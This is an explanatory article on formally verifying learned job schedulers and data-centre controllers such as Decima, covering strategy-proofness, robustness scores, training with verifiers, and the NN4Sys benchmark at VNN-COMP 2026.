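Wu and colleagues based their case for verification on what users expect. People who share a cluster want short completion times, but they also want strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by misdescribing their jobs, and a "sharing incentive", which means that nobody would do better with a private share of the machines. If users can manipulate the scheduler, everyone may wait longer. Wu and colleagues warn that losing such a property could cost millions of dollars at scale, but they give no estimate to support the figure.

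Until then, researchers had proved these properties only for simple hand-written policies. Wu and colleagues hoped that a tool for checking learned schedulers would let designers correct them without giving up much speed. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues had already published *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* in 2019, and Dethise and colleagues had applied verification to learned networked systems in 2021. But to their knowledge, Wu and colleagues were the first to verify job schedulers built on GNNs.

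### What a high reward can hide

Narodytska, Sharif and Singh also worked on a study of Aria Graph AI, a VMware project to manage data centres automatically. Its controller is a neural network that reads performance measurements and adjusts a setting, such as the level of a cache. According to Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters* (2022), VMware periodically retrains the controller on records from customers' systems. Each time, someone must decide whether to install the new version, usually by comparing rewards on test data.

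Chakravarthy and colleagues added two scores, which they computed with abstract interpretation. The robustness score is the percentage of sampled states in which changing the relevant measurements by up to 5% provably leaves the controller's action the same. The monotonicity score reflects how reliably the action moves in the expected direction as certain measurements rise. They compared four controllers, trained about a week apart on similar workloads:

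| Controller | Reward | Robustness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131.5 | 99.0 | 88.1 |
| 2 | 132.1 | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 131.8 | 98.0 | 86.1 |
| 4 | 131.9 | 99.0 | 94.1 |

The rewards differ by less than 0.5%, but the monotonicity scores differ by eight points. Controller 4 was also the most robust when the measurements changed by more than 5%, so Chakravarthy and colleagues judged it the best behaved. However, they used simulated data and did not test whether the more monotone controller performed better on new workloads, so the practical value of the extra eight points is unknown.

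A later study, *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), found a clearer example of a reward hiding bad behaviour. It re-examined a learned autoscaler, a controller that adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes. The autoscaler's designers had combined three penalties into one score, giving reconfigurations a weight of only 0.01. In normal conditions, the autoscaler reconfigured the system about 1,500 times per test window, compared with 56 times for a simple threshold rule. This difference barely affected the score, though an operator might care a great deal about it.

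### Verification as part of a cycle

If Decima's training needs adjusting, one option is to add the counterexamples to the training data. Singh and colleagues caution in their 2025 monograph that this usually does not produce a network that a verifier can prove safe. A network trained on some bad inputs may still fail on others, and even a faultless network may be too hard for the verifier to analyse.

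The monograph, which Singh wrote with seven co-authors, treats verification as one step in a cycle. Developers train a network, and an expert writes specifications for it. If the network satisfies enough of them, the developers deploy it. Otherwise they repair it, for instance with further training, and check it again. After deployment, they watch for inputs that differ from the training data. Such inputs lead to new specifications and another round of repair. With Decima, an unfamiliar kind of job could start a new round.

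Singh and colleagues accept that a developer may require only a large fraction of the specifications to hold. That is reasonable for accidental errors, provided the specifications resemble real use. It is less reassuring for strategy-proofness, because users who profit from a lie will repeat it, so even a rare loophole could be exploited often. But they would first have to find it, probably by trial and error, since most users cannot inspect the network or see everyone else's jobs.

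In the monograph, Singh and colleagues also call verifying local properties "not ideal", though doing so still covers more than testing can. They say global properties are hard to formulate for images and language, where a single feature, such as one pixel, has no clear meaning. Scheduling does not have this problem, because the number of tasks left in a stage means the same thing in every state. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues could formulate a global version of strategy-proofness.

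### Are learned schedulers in use?

A faulty scheduler can cost millions only if someone uses it to run a large cluster. Khilji and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has not reached production at scale in orchestration, despite more than a decade of research. Orchestration is the work of deciding where services and jobs run and how much computing power they get. Google's Borg and the standard scalers in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed orchestrator, follow engineered rules. Google's Autopilot combines such rules with a recommender that learns from past examples.

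This conclusion rests on published descriptions of a few well-known systems, and companies do not always disclose which systems they run. VMware's account of retraining on customers' records suggests that at least one learned controller was in commercial use, although Chakravarthy and colleagues do not say how widely it was used.

Operators also need a reason to switch. Mao and colleagues reported that Decima improved average job completion time by 21% over tuned rules on a 25-machine Spark cluster. Khilji and colleagues could not repeat that comparison because the released code contains a simulator instead of the cluster set-up. It also lacks a runnable version of Graphene, one of the strongest baselines in the original simulations. After training Decima for the full 10,000 rounds, they found it was 3.0% better than the strongest conventional scheduler in the release, which divides the executors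 among the jobs.

The 3.0% gain is much smaller than the 21% people cite for Decima, and it is the one that outsiders can reproduce. It does not refute the 21%, because the two results come from comparisons with different rivals in different test environments.

Khilji and colleagues also wrote a scheduler that favours the job with the least work left. They call it a stronger rival, and Decima beat it too, but their figures cast doubt on whether it was stronger. In the test where they disturbed only Decima's inputs, Decima's average completion time was about 2,000 units lower than the bundled scheduler's and about 150,000 units lower than the new one's. If both comparisons used the same workloads, the new scheduler was much slower than the bundled one, so beating it is weak evidence that Decima performs well.

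Decima's advantage also depended on how out of date its information was. At the longest delay the simulator is calibrated for, Decima beat the bundled scheduler in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%. At a quarter of that delay, the bundled scheduler won 24 of the 30 runs.

The choice of baseline mattered even more for the learned autoscaler. When measurements arrived ten seconds late, it beat the threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, but it beat a controller that Khilji and colleagues built to the Kubernetes specification by only 23. That controller had a lower cost than the autoscaler in the other three conditions they tested, including normal operation.

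### Does one bad decision matter?

In the test that disturbed only Decima's inputs, Khilji and colleagues chose small changes to make its top-ranked action less likely. The average probability of that action fell from 0.341 to 0.279, but Decima kept its lead in average completion time. They saw the same pattern in DeepRM, an earlier learned scheduler. The disturbance changed DeepRM's top-ranked action in about 70% of states, but the reported margins imply that average slowdown rose by only about 2.5%.

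One possible explanation is that many actions are about equally good, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. To test this, Khilji and colleagues retrained DeepRM with three visible actions instead of ten. The disturbance did no detectable extra harm, so the experiment did not support that explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

These results make it harder to argue that one flawed decision would damage the whole cluster. Most of the properties Wu and colleagues checked concern single decisions, and violating one may have almost no effect on average performance. The experiments are not conclusive, because the disturbances were far smaller than the exaggerations in the tests with vegas and were not designed to promote a particular job.

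Average completion time also doesn't reflect the unfairness that strategy-proofness is meant to prevent. Suppose two 10-second jobs are waiting for one executor. Whichever goes first, they finish at 10 and 20 seconds, an average of 15. If the owner of the second job lies to get ahead, that job finishes 10 seconds sooner and the other finishes 10 seconds later, but the average stays the same. Checking for strategy-proofness is therefore easier to justify as protection for honest users than as a way to keep the cluster fast.

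### Proof as a condition of deployment

Learned schedulers may be scarce in production because operators are waiting for guarantees. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar view from the researchers behind NN4Sys, a set of verification problems about neural networks in computer systems. They say that many such networks lack strict safety guarantees, and they hope verification will give developers the confidence to use them in critical systems. If they are right, the scarcity of deployed schedulers is a reason to develop verifiers.

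A guarantee would remove only one obstacle. Khilji and colleagues conclude that the published comparisons cannot establish whether learned controllers outperform the ones operators already have. A proof that Decima is strategy-proof would not show whether an operator should expect a gain of 3% or 21%. First-come, first-served scheduling is also strategy-proof, and it does not need a neural-network verifier. An operator would want both the proof and evidence of a worthwhile improvement over a controller in actual use.

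### Building the property into training

A designer can also use a verifier during training instead of waiting until the end. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) does this for congestion control, which limits how much data a sender may have in transit across a network. It starts from Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the limit set by a standard algorithm. Orca outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1 and multiplies the standard limit by $2^{2a}$, so it can cut the limit to a quarter or raise it fourfold.

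At each training step, C3 computes a range that contains every output the controller could give for a set of inputs, and measures how far that range extends beyond what the property allows. Suppose the output must not exceed 0 and the range runs from −0.6 to 0.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. If an update lowers the top of the range to 0.1, the controller still fails the check, but a reward based on the distance over the limit increases. A pass-or-fail reward would give the training algorithm no sign of progress until the property held completely.

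Yang and colleagues report that training with a performance property cut 95th-percentile queueing delays by up to 78% compared with Orca, with similar use of the available bandwidth. The proofs cover large parts of the input space but not all of it.

The same approach could in principle penalise Decima according to how far a dishonest job's score can rise above its rivals'. This would be difficult because vegas often takes minutes to answer one query, and training involves a very large number of steps. C3 keeps its analysis fast by tracking a simple range for each value, but over Decima's 140 layers such ranges could become too wide to be informative. Singh and colleagues also warn that training with an imprecise verifier can make a network substantially less accurate.

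### Comparing related runs

Like vegas, most work on verifying learned controllers in networking starts from concrete states. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) object that each check covers very little and that an expert has to choose the states. The second objection applies to the Decima results, which depended heavily on how Wu and colleagues selected their test states.

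Their framework, diffRL, lets the starting state vary too. It compares two runs of the same controller $\pi$, one on an input $x$ and the other on a changed input $x + s$, and requires that

$$f(\pi(x), \pi(x+s)) \le d$$

for every $x$ in a chosen region and every permitted change $s$. The function $f$ measures the difference between the two actions, and $d$ is the largest acceptable difference.

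Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming, chooses among six quality levels. Suppose a small change in its measurements should never move the choice by more than two levels. Twelve ordered pairs of levels are at least three apart, and each would break the rule. diffRL uses a verifier to check, for each pair separately, whether any permitted inputs can make the first run choose one level and the second run choose the other. If no such inputs exist for any of the twelve pairs, the property holds for all permitted inputs. Splitting the problem into pairs introduces no approximation.

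For strategy-proofness, $x$ would be the honest report and $x + s$ the exaggerated one, which is essentially the global property that Wu and colleagues left unchecked. Zangooei and colleagues found meaningful counterexamples in controllers for video streaming, wireless networks and congestion control. But they say their method is feasible because the networks are small and have few possible actions. Pensieve has 25 inputs and six outputs, while Decima's network is far deeper once message passing is written out.

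Zangooei and colleagues also help to justify vegas's simplifying assumption that the scheduler always takes its highest-scoring action. They report that designers commonly train such controllers to choose at random but remove the randomness at deployment. Decima's released code keeps the random choice, but an operator might well remove it, and the proofs would then describe the deployed scheduler more closely.

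### Readable rules

An operator could instead schedule jobs without a neural network. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It produced a short scheduling rule for Google's data centres, in ordinary code that engineers can read. This keeps some of the benefit of automated search without spreading the result across thousands of parameters.

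Readable code makes a loophole easier to find but does not remove it. Anyone who reads Khilji and colleagues' least-work-first scheduler can see that it rewards understating a job's size. An operator can then measure job sizes instead of trusting users, or choose another rule. Finding the equivalent weakness in Decima took a specialised verifier.

### What verifiers now check

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives some idea of which learned components researchers can verify routinely. Its 2026 edition included NN4Sys, a benchmark with 194 problems about 11 networks. Two are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. Four estimate how many records a query will return, and five choose the quality of streamed video. The specifications limit the prediction error or require the output to rise with a particular input. Singh co-wrote the 2024 paper that describes the benchmark.

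The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 properties within a six-hour total time limit. The next three tools proved 184, 163 and 121, and no other tool proved more than 37. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so its tool may suit these problems especially well. Because every property holds, the results don't measure how well the tools find faults in such systems.

The NN4Sys researchers also simplified some of the networks. A learned index normally consists of several small networks, the first of which selects which of the others to use. Verifiers handle that selection step poorly, so the researchers trained one larger network to replace them, but a proof about the larger network does not carry over to the original design.

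NN4Sys does not include a job scheduler, but two developments in 2026 could make one easier to add. The competition introduced an input format that can describe several uses of the same network in one problem, which is needed to compare honest and exaggerated reports. Vibecheck's developers built the tool, which placed second, in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Wu and colleagues did not try outside verifiers on Decima because of the programming effort, which is probably a much smaller obstacle now.
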